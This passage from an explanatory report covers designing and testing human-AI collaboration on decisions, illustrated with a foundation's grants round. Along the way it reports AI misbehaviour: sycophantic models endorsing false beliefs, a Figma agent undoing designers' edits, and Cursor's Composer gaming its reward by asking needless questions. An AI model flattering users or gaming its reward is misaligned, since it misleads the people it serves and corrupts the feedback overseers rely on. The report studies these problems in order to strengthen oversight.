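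With several analyses on screen, people gave the extreme result less weight. Their weight of advice fell by 0.28, so someone who started 10 points away from the extreme result would move almost 3 points less towards it. Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine analyses. They spent 138 seconds longer reviewing, and rated the material about 0.7 points more complex and its presentation about 0.4 points more demanding on nine-point scales.

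Showing nine analyses had little more effect than showing three. With nine, estimated reliance on extremes was slightly lower and estimated mental load slightly higher, but all of these differences could be due to chance. With about 24 people in each group, the study could also have missed a useful improvement. A designer can reasonably start by showing three analyses.

The best argument for showing alternatives is that people seldom think of them. In one study, only six of 48 participants named a specific variable or statistical model to change when asked what they would try next.

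The size of the benefit is less certain, because a single extreme analysis is the worst case. An agent that chose one of the nine at random would choose the highest or lowest only 22% of the time, and one that chose the median would also have pulled people towards the median. The median is also not necessarily correct. People's range of plausible answers barely widened, even after they saw analyses that contradicted each other. A few looked for the single correct analysis, and one chose the analysis closest to their own beliefs.

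The participants also had no private knowledge about the monkeys, whereas the teacher had some about the children. The study is therefore good evidence that alternatives reduce the influence of a single result, but it didn't test whether people can find the result that is valid for them.

To help designers build such displays, the researchers reviewed 56 papers on systems that present several options and sorted the design choices into eight dimensions. A designer working on the grants officer's display might make those choices like this.

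| Dimension | Possible answer for the grants round |
|---|---|
| Objective | Let the officer apply facts and preferences the agent lacks |
| Structure | Put the definition of "small" before the weight for size, which depends on it |
| Who acts | The agent generates alternatives and the officer selects |
| Timing | Once, when the draft shortlist is ready |
| Quantity | Three shortlists, with more on request |
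| Explanation | Mark the choices that change the most awards |
| Visual form | A column for each shortlist and a row for each choice |
| Interaction | The officer switches a choice and the agent reruns the list |

The dimensions describe what designers have built, which doesn't establish what works. The experiment varied only the quantity.

### Showing choices while the agent works

A path map appears after the agent finishes, but people could also use the time they spend waiting. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waits of a few seconds to several minutes (Pu, Cai and colleagues, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 2026). Ten often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions, but most found its running record hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Nobody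 could tell how long a wait would last, so even those who turned to something else had to keep checking on the agent.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel in the same browser tab as the agent. It lists decisions the agent made that the prompt didn't specify, along with directions the user might explore. For example, someone building a tool for organising shared dinners might learn that the agent picked a formula for the number of dishes. Clicking that line opens the code behind it, and the user can ask questions about it in a side chat.

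Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4 | 6 |
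| Felt their attention drift | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5 | 6 |

The last row measures what the decision list is meant to improve, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). But in interviews, six participants described catching unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, and one noticed early that it was building the wrong game. The side chat may explain much of the difference in the other rows. The comparison version had no panel, so the study can't separate the effect of the decision list from that of having a side chat to think aloud in. The study also didn't grade the finished videos and tools.

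Some of the extra mental demand came from suggestions that got too far ahead of the user. One participant was still following up an idea when the panel offered another, and described a loop of "thinking ahead on the step that you're thinking ahead on". A designer with no coding background had no use for decisions about an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent got its fonts and spacing.

#### Why the panel can't act

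Sidecar can read the agent's conversation, reasoning and code, but it can't change any of them. Text reaches the main agent only if the user moves it to the main message box and sends it. This lets people work on half-formed ideas without the main agent acting on them. One participant normally had to tell agents not to start coding during brainstorming, and several used the panel to store notes they couldn't send without interrupting the run. A panel that could edit might also overwrite the main agent's work, much as the agent in Figma undid designers' changes.

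The disadvantage is that the main agent carries on with a bad choice until the user steps in. Pista, a spreadsheet agent, instead pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that later steps depend on, and groups the minor operations in between. If the user edits a step, Pista reruns the later steps as a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared Pista with an ordinary agent in a study of 16 people. Participants explained the agent's work in more depth after using Pista, but they completed about the same share of the task (53% against 50%). One participant felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted Pista more. Frequent pauses could also bring back approval fatigue over a long run.

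### Previewing what a choice would lead to

People may understand a choice without knowing its consequences. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose that agents simulate several futures before anyone commits to one. In their example, a trip-planning agent proposes a flight with a one-hour connection. Along with asking for approval, it shows a 30% risk of delay, a later flight that avoids the risk for another $50, and a route through a different airport. The designer has to decide how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and in how much detail.

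He and Lim call this a perspective paper and report no user study, so it offers no evidence that previews improve decisions. They also warn that language models may invent plausible futures or leave out important dependencies. That risk varies within the same job. The grants agent can preview the effect of a new weight exactly, because it only has to recalculate 60 scores. A preview of how a charity will spend the money over two years would be a forecast, and the screen should label it as a forecast.

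### Before, during or after

Asking before the work starts lets the user make the choice, but it can make people less careful about everything else. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations on everyday decisions, and asked some of them two clarifying questions first. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement in the written brief. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendations, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the flawed ones unchanged, compared with 39%.

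People were most likely to miss a flaw when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. For instance, a brief required a smart lock to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally, then recommended a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations with flaws like this, but only 43% when the flaw concerned a topic that hadn't come up. An answered question is evidence that the assistant understood one point, but people seem to have assumed that it understood the rest of the topic too.

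They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% against 61%). Some of that added acceptance was reasonable, because the questions had produced answers that fitted their preferences. But agents don't always ask about the right things. Only 24% of the questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark were about a requirement the user had left out, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question didn't raise its score.

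Listing assumptions afterwards also has problems. In a test with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues added a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the agent's record. Participants correctly judged 77% of the agent's answers with the checklist and 73% with the plain record. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. Green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them. Every task had one right answer, so the list of assumptions had little chance to be useful.

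| When | Useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | Choices that someone can foresee and that shape all the work | People may check the result less |
| Showing during the run | Choices that arise midway and affect later steps | It takes attention, and the user has to be there |
| Showing afterwards | Choices whose effects the agent can now calculate | Changes mean rework, and may come too late |

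Neither the path-map study nor the Sidecar study compared these three directly, so the table is a judgement about where each fits. Both samples are also narrow. The path-map participants came from one university and the researchers' own networks. The Sidecar participants all worked at one large technology company, already used agents regularly and spent about 15 minutes on each assigned task. Five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. No participant in either study had to keep using the result afterwards.

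### Choosing which choices to show

An agent may make hundreds of choices in a grants round, and a list of them all would be as hard to read as its full record. The interface should show a choice if changing it would alter the result and the user might well want to change it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *Value of Information* to decide when an agent should ask a question, and their method matched or beat hand-tuned rules in four domains. Reading a line takes less effort than answering a question, so the interface can show choices that would not be important enough to ask about.

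1. Have the agent record each choice the request left open, with the main alternatives. Then run it again under different instructions and compare the records, because an agent may not recognise its own habits. The agent in Anthropic's coin-flip trial, for example, had strong defaults of its own.
2. Change one choice at a time, rerun the work and measure how much the result changes. Try the most influential choices together too, since two may matter only in combination.
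3. Estimate how likely the user is to disagree with the agent's choice. Past corrections are the best guide. Without any, ask several officers to make the choice independently and count how many differ from the agent.
4. Multiply the two numbers and show the highest-scoring choices first.
5. Also show any choice that would change a large part of the result or lead to something irreversible, even if disagreement seems unlikely.

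For the grants officer, the figures might look like this.

| The agent's choice | Awards that would change | Chance the officer differs | Expected changes | When to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure size by staff, not income | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | Ask first |
| Treat missing reserves as zero | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | During the run |
| Count a past award in a charity's favour | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | Afterwards |
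| Use the latest accounts, not a three-year average | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | Afterwards |
| Measure need by district, not neighbourhood | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | Afterwards, under step 5 |
| Round scores to whole numbers | 0 | 60% | 0 | Only on request |

The chance of disagreement is the least reliable number in the table. If 40% of officers actually prefer to measure need by neighbourhood, that choice matters as much as the definition of "small". Step 5 protects against this error because the agent can measure the five changed awards directly.

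The wording of these choices matters too. Sidecar's designer ignored decisions about an algorithm, and an officer may likewise skip a line that reads "need aggregated at district level". The officer can see why the same choice matters if the line reads "Measuring need by neighbourhood would replace five of these ten charities".

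## Training the model to work as a partner

A shared screen can have spaces for the agent's questions, assumptions and objections, but they stay empty if the underlying model answers at once, doesn't disclose its uncertainty or agrees with everything. When the grants officer types that new groups should come first, such an agent produces a new shortlist within seconds without raising any questions or objections. Better controls can't fix this, because the behavior comes from how developers trained the model.

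### How rewarding single replies teaches guessing

Developers usually train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and the chat model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. The people comparing replies usually don't see how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

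Suppose the officer asks for the ten best small charities without defining "small". The agent could assume that size means income, which is right 60% of the time, and return a full list. Someone who sees only the agent's reply might score that list 7 out of 10, but score a question about what "small" means 3 out of 10 because it contains no list.

Now suppose the same person scores the finished conversation. A right guess gets 9, but a wrong one gets 5 because the officer has to spot the error and ask for a new list. Guessing averages 7.4, while asking gets 8.5, which is 9 minus half a point for the bother of answering. Training on whole conversations therefore favours asking, whereas training on single replies favours guessing. If the guess were right 95% of the time, it would average 8.8, and the agent should go ahead without asking. This is the same trade-off as in the utility rule for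 asking, except that the model learns it from examples.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on the likely outcome of the conversation, in four steps.

1. Take a conversation up to the user's latest message and have the model write several candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, have another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user has a goal that the model can't see.
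3. Score each conversation that results.
4. Average the scores for each candidate, and train the model to prefer the candidates with the highest averages.

The score for a conversation is roughly:

task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the researchers tried simulating one, two or three turns ahead and found that two was a good compromise.

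In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences. The immediate answer scored higher on helpfulness, even though it was wrong, but the questions scored much higher on the measure that accounted for later turns in the conversation.

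Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on recreating 100 online articles and solving 600 programming problems and 200 hard maths problems. They compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. These are the results for one of the four versions they trained.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
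|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, articles | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, programs | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline, but in maths the gain amounts to four more correct answers per hundred. Interactivity rose much more, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded a similar score.

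The model also learned to ask for clarification more often even when a question was clear. On a separate set of questions, it asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%.

In a study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, compared with the original model. The prompted model was the slowest, partly because it kept asking unnecessary questions. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another said CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Participants rated their own documents, so the study is good evidence that people liked working this way but weaker evidence that they wrote better.

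### Who plays the user

CollabLLM learned from a language model told to act like a user. Such models tend to be cooperative and write clear, complete messages, unlike an officer who types "no, the other one" between phone calls.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a role-playing model, and another had learned from messages real people had sent to ChatGPT. In the test, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn.

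People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the realistic simulator 58% of the time. The first assistant had adapted to its training partner, scoring 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but only 72.9 with the realistic simulator. The second scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the realistic simulator. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help significantly, but using one as the realistic simulator did.

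This doesn't overturn the result for CollabLLM, which used a larger assistant and a different reward. The people in the newer study also judged one reply at a time, so a question that would have helped three turns later may have been rated too low. Still, a gain with a role-playing user is poor evidence of a gain with real people.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had the simulated user rate each reply from 1 to 5 before writing its next message. Developers can use those ratings as the reward to train an assistant, so they don't need a separate model to judge the conversation. The resulting assistants were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, with less than half the computing.

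The ratings cover only what a user could realistically notice, which makes the simulation more realistic but could make the reward worse. If the model confidently gives a wrong figure for a charity's reserves and the simulated officer has no way to tell, the model gets the same reward as it would for the correct figure. A developer would need to add a separate check for accuracy.

Other successors focus on asking questions. *CIGAsk*, a method from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), combines a reward for questions that yield useful information with a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. The model asked good questions but too rarely with only the first reward, and asked more often but less productively with only the bonus. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to question the user before a long research task, then passes a more detailed request to the agent that does the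 research.

Both methods rely on a user with a definite intention. CIGAsk's main experiments used a simulator with full access to that intention, and IntentRL assumes that it stays fixed during the conversation. An officer who is still deciding how much weight to give need fits neither assumption. Training on users with definite intentions could teach an agent to extract an answer when it should be helping the officer form one.

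### Sycophancy

An agent can ask excellent questions and still be sycophantic, endorsing whatever the officer replies. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that is meant to win approval and goes beyond what the evidence supports. Preference training encourages it if people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects sycophancy rates from earlier research. In one study, models abandoned their first answer and adopted the user's in 58% of cases. In another, they agreed with users' false claims about 64% of the time on average. In a third, they endorsed people's actions 49–51% more often than other people did.

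These figures measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. Google's Gemini ranked most sycophantic on a test of agreement about facts (SycEval) and least sycophantic on a test of flattering validation (ELEPHANT). For a shared decision, the most relevant test may be one like SYCON Bench, which, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), measures how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure. If an officer pushes back twice on a low score, the model should change it only after the officer supplies a new fact or argument.

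User ratings will catch only part of the sycophancy problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people liked the excited side of sycophancy but not its obsequious side. Developers who train on such ratings may remove the grovelling but keep the unearned enthusiasm.

#### Conversations that people rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to rate each conversation's "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

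The most common kind of severe case, a potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. The model most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating what they already thought. In the worst examples, it told people who believed they were being followed that the evidence was "CONFIRMED".

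Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. So neither users' ratings nor a model used in their place reliably discourages disempowering replies.

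The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and some of those people may have wanted someone else to decide. The study also measures the potential for harm more than harm itself. It found signs that a user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, but people who regret a decision may never return to say so.

It is unclear whether the problem is growing. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreement and flattery in models released at different times and found no substantial upward trend in either.

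### One-sided advocacy

The agent in Anthropic's coin-flip trial caused the opposite problem by arguing honestly for one defensible option even when analysts disagreed. That agent would score well on a test of sycophancy. Training a model to resist pressure could make one-sided advocacy worse unless it also teaches the model to present the other side.

There are fewer measurements of this behaviour. The scale that Sharma and colleagues used comes fairly close to measuring it, because a conversation gets the best grade on value judgements only if the model offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. But the scale was meant for personal conversations, and a choice between two statistical methods might not count as a value judgement.

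A developer could test for both problems with the same file. To check for sycophancy, the developer would tell the agent in one run that the officer prefers the established charity, and in another that the officer prefers the new group. The agent's assessment of the facts shouldn't change. To check for advocacy, the developer would remove the agent's recommendation and ask readers to guess it from the rest of the reply. If they nearly always guess correctly when experts consider both options defensible, the agent is presenting one side.

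The second test could also be used as a training reward, but only for decisions that experts have already judged open. Otherwise the model would learn to give a sound charity and a sham one equally good write-ups.

### What the developers' documents ask for

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a published description of how it should behave. It treats respect for the user's autonomy as part of helpfulness. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. In the grants officer's case, the agent would object to a fourth grant for the same charity, record the objection and then make the change.

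Under the constitution, Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but shouldn't ask more than necessary on simple tasks. It should avoid sycophancy and shouldn't encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, for example, when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

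OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). Under the spec, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. An earlier version had a rule against sycophancy, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI's aim that models should "behave more like a firm sounding board". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

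OpenAI also wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this partly on the grounds that the company values human autonomy. The chain of command protects an officer's right to decide, but the software's developer ranks above the officer and could still tell the agent to favour cheap projects.

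The two companies agree on a good deal, and their rules would suit a collaborative interface. But the model still has to learn in training how to apply words such as "genuine" and "appropriate", which is the hard part. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match its constitution, so a designer should test the model instead of relying on the document.

### Do careless approvals train worse partners?

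Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in which poor oversight makes later models harder to oversee. A tired officer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer records the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next officer even less likely to look closely. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

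| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve agents' work without much attention | Fairly good, though a high approval rate can't prove it |
| Developers turn users' reactions into rewards | Shown for at least one commercial product |
| Models change their behaviour to collect those rewards | Shown |
| Careless approvals produce smoother, less informative plans | Conjecture |
| Such plans make people less careful | Indirect: fluent explanations increase reliance |

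The best evidence for the middle steps comes from Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training new versions on users' reactions, as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Other developers can build similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents software that turns each click on "accept" or "reject" into an immediate reward.

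Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, Composer would have made far fewer edits.

This supports the claim that rewards from users can distort an agent's behaviour. Unexpectedly, though, Composer added friction, whereas Mitchell and colleagues worry about agents that remove it. The episode also shows that counting questions can mislead as a measure of collaboration, since these questions protected the model's score and did little for the user.

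Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they are trying to get something done. That seems reasonable for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for a grants shortlist, where a poor choice may look fine for two years. Users' silence is also weak evidence of approval. In the ChatGPT conversations that Naous and colleagues used, a model classified 14% of users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise, and the rest as neutral.

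A simple calculation shows when the loop could start. Suppose one charity's accounts look doubtful, and the agent can flag the problem or leave it out. Officers who read carefully approve 90% of plans with the flag and 50% without it, because they often find the problem themselves. Officers in a hurry approve 70% with the flag, which looks like more work, and 95% without it. If *s* is the share of careful reviews, the approval rates are:

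- with the flag: 0.70 + 0.20*s*
- without it: 0.95 − 0.45*s*

The agent earns more approvals by leaving the problem out when *s* is below about 0.38. Above that, training on approvals teaches it to flag problems. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the loop isn't inevitable and could even help the officers if enough of them read carefully.

A developer could test the conjecture directly by training two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired ones, and comparing the copies' plans. For agents already in use, Mitchell and colleagues propose the less demanding check of tracking whether output becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue.

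They also argue that developers should audit approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent. The grants officer's foundation should first find out whether its officers' clicks are training the agent at all. If they are, it could help by planting errors in some shortlists and sending the vendor only approvals from officers who caught them.

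## Testing whether people and systems decide together

An officer can spend an hour at a shared screen and still finish with the agent's original list. An observer who saw the edits, questions and replies might well call it collaboration. The foundation needs a test that can show when an officer using the shared screen had no effect on the awards.

### Four ways to make the same decisions

The foundation can use last year's 60 applications, so no charity loses a grant because of the experiment. It randomly assigns each officer to work either alone, with the approval screen, or with the shared screen. The agent also does the whole round by itself.

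| Comparison | What a difference would establish |
|---|---|
| Officer alone and agent alone | Which is more accurate, and how often one is right when the other is wrong |
| Approval screen and officer alone | Whether the agent's list helps the officer |
| Approval screen and agent alone | Whether the officer's approval improves the list |
| Shared screen and the better of the two alone | Whether the pair achieves complementary performance |
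| Shared screen and approval screen | Whether the design of the interface matters |

Only the last comparison tests the design, and only if both screens use the same model and documents. If the shared screen also had a newer model, any improvement might come from the model.

A model's effect can depend on how people use it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work. Non-experts who used a language model for feedback came closer to expert quality, while experts who had the model write most of the content produced worse work because they anchored on its draft.

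Comparing accuracy works only for decisions with a right answer, such as whether a charity is eligible. Decisions that depend on values require tests of influence.

The foundation can test for joint decisions with little extra work. After a session on the shared screen, the foundation gives the agent the facts the officer typed in, but none of the officer's weights or choices, and has it draw up the list again. If the agent picks the same ten charities, the officer supplied information but no judgement that affected the list, and a form would have worked as well. If it picks the same ten even without those facts, the officer only approved the agent's list. The agent's output may vary by chance, so the foundation should repeat these runs several times.

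### Randomising what the agent favours

Anthropic's coin-flip trial is a model for the first influence test. Four choices in the grants round would suit this test: measuring a charity's size by staff or income, measuring need by district or neighbourhood, using one year's accounts or a three-year average, and counting a past award in the charity's favour or ignoring it.

1. Ask experts to confirm that both options are defensible. Check that officers working alone split fairly evenly between them.
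2. For each officer and each choice, flip a coin to decide which option the agent will favour. Instruct it to argue for that option honestly.
3. Use the same instructions on both screens.
4. Count how often the officer's final choice matches the coin.

If the agent has no influence, officers will match the coin 50% of the time. The coin's effect is twice the agreement rate minus 100%, so it is 72 percentage points at 86% agreement and 40 at 70%. A drop from 86% to 70% therefore removes almost half of the agent's influence.

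Some influence is acceptable, because an officer may follow the agent after hearing a good argument. A second coin flip can help distinguish persuasion from deference. For each choice, it determines whether the agent gives its strongest reasons or reasons that are true but barely relevant. Officers who follow the agent equally often in both cases probably aren't weighing its reasons.

Telling participants about the coin beforehand would spoil the test. The foundation should still ask for their consent to a study of how agents affect decisions, and explain the hidden instructions afterwards.

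### How many officers the test needs

Suppose officers agree with the coin 86% of the time on the approval screen, as analysts did in the coin-flip trial, and the foundation wants to detect a fall to 70% on the shared screen. The usual standards are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

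*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 0.86 and 0.70, the part in square brackets is 0.1204 + 0.21, or 0.3304, and the squared difference is 0.0256. The formula gives just over 101, so each group needs 102 decisions.

That would be about 26 officers making four decisions each, if the decisions were independent. They probably aren't, because some officers defer more than others. If two decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6, times as many decisions, which is about 163 decisions from 41 officers.

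The number is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| Fall to 70%, four decisions each, correlation 0.2 | 41 |
| Correlation of 0.5 instead | 64 |
| Eight decisions each instead of four | 31 |
| Fall to 60% instead of 70% | 17 |
| Fall to 78% instead of 70% | 144 |

Adding decisions per officer helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs at least 21 officers, no matter how many decisions each officer makes.

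Few foundations employ 82 grants officers, so several could run the test together, or each officer could use both screens in random order, with different applications on each. Comparing officers with themselves removes some of the variation between people, so about 22 officers might be enough if the correlation is the same within and between screens. But someone who has just used the shared screen may keep looking for hidden choices on the approval screen, which would make the two screens seem more alike than they are.

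The foundation should also decide in advance how to interpret a disappointing result. If 41 officers per group agree with the coin 86% of the time on both screens, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 10 points either way, which would rule out a fall of 16 points. With 10 officers per group, the interval would be about twice as wide, and the same result would not rule out that fall.

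### Facts that only one side has

The second influence test checks whether information that only the officers have affects the result. The foundation picks a charity whose application is likely but not certain to succeed, and tells a randomly chosen half of the officers that the charity's director has just left. The agent doesn't have this news, and it isn't in the application file.

To find out how much the news should matter, the foundation also runs some sessions in which the file includes it, so both the officer and the agent know. Suppose this lowers the charity's chance of an award from 70% to 20%, a drop of 50 points. Suppose also that when only the officer has the news, the chance falls to 60% with the approval screen and to 30% with the shared screen. These drops of 10 and 40 points mean that 20% of the news's full effect reaches the result with the approval screen and 80% with the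 shared screen.

A person can also count the same information twice. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) describes MIT research on AI advice that repeats something a person already knows. If the person doesn't realise this, the advice won't make them more accurate and can make them less so. In the grants round, the officer might type in the news about the director, see the agent lower its score, and take the lower score as a second reason for doubt. If the charity's chance then fell from 70% to 5%, the drop would be 130% of what it should be.

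Some officers should receive a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the charity's move to the building next door. If they mark the charity down as much for this as for losing its director, they are reacting to being given a secret rather than to its content.

The foundation also needs to test whether the agent's knowledge affects the result. It could add a note on page 38 of the accounts saying that a large loan is due next month. The agent will read the note, but the officer probably won't. On the approval screen, the loan can affect the result through the agent's ranking. On the shared screen, an officer could raise the charity's score without learning about the loan, so the collaborative design might do worse on this half of the test.

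### Ratings, ownership and speed

Asking officers whether they felt in control would cost much less, but feeling that a decision is one's own is poor evidence of having made it. About half of the analysts surveyed in the coin-flip trial felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's, even though coin flips had determined most of the analysis.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to handle wrong advice worst with the designs they liked most. Good ratings therefore can't establish that officers decided anything, but the foundation should still collect them because officers who hate the shared screen will stop using it.

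Judging a session by its speed favours supervision, since the fastest session is one in which the officer clicks "approve" without reading. A slow session isn't evidence of collaboration either, as the officer may have spent the time looking for a button.

Counts of edits and messages can mislead, even though they look more objective. People who edited plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* made the good ones worse, and Composer learned to ask questions that protected its score. Kulveit and colleagues warn that before developers train a model to improve a measure taken from usage logs, they need to know whether the measure tracks what it is supposed to. The foundation can check this by seeing whether officers who edit more also follow the coin less often.

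### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

When a decision has a right answer, the foundation will want to know why a pair did badly. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reviews the usual measures, which count how often people accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, much like *a* and *r* in the eligibility example.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such counts can lead to contradictions. If a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. But researchers often find that most of the individual errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person relies on the AI too much.

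Their solution separates how often people follow the system from whether they follow it in the right cases. The reliance level is the probability that the person's final answer is the system's, given that the two initially disagreed. Four scores then describe the situation:

- the baseline, *R*₀, is the better of always following the system and never following it
- the benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always follows whichever party is more likely to be right
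- the constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the system exactly as often as the real person does
- the actual score is *B*

The difference *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining the two answers could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

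The first is the loss from following the system too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from being unable to tell its good advice from its bad.

In the eligibility example, the system was right in 24 of the 38 disagreements and the officer in 14. Suppose the officer had visited 18 of the 38 charities and was right about 11 of them, but was right about only 3 of the other 20, leaving the system right about 17. The best rule is for the officer to trust their own judgement on charities they have visited and follow the system on the rest. Together with the 56 answers that both got right, this scores 56 + 11 + 17 = 84. The baseline is 80, so the unit is the difference, 4.

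| The officer follows the system in | Actual score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 disagreements | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 29, chosen at random | 77.6 | 82 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 20, chosen at random | 75.3 | 84 | 0 | 2.2 |

The officer in the last row relies on the system exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, yet has the lowest score of the three. This officer needs to know that the system is weaker on charities the officer has visited. Advice to trust the system more, or less, would not address this. The officer in the first row needs a reason to stop deferring every time.

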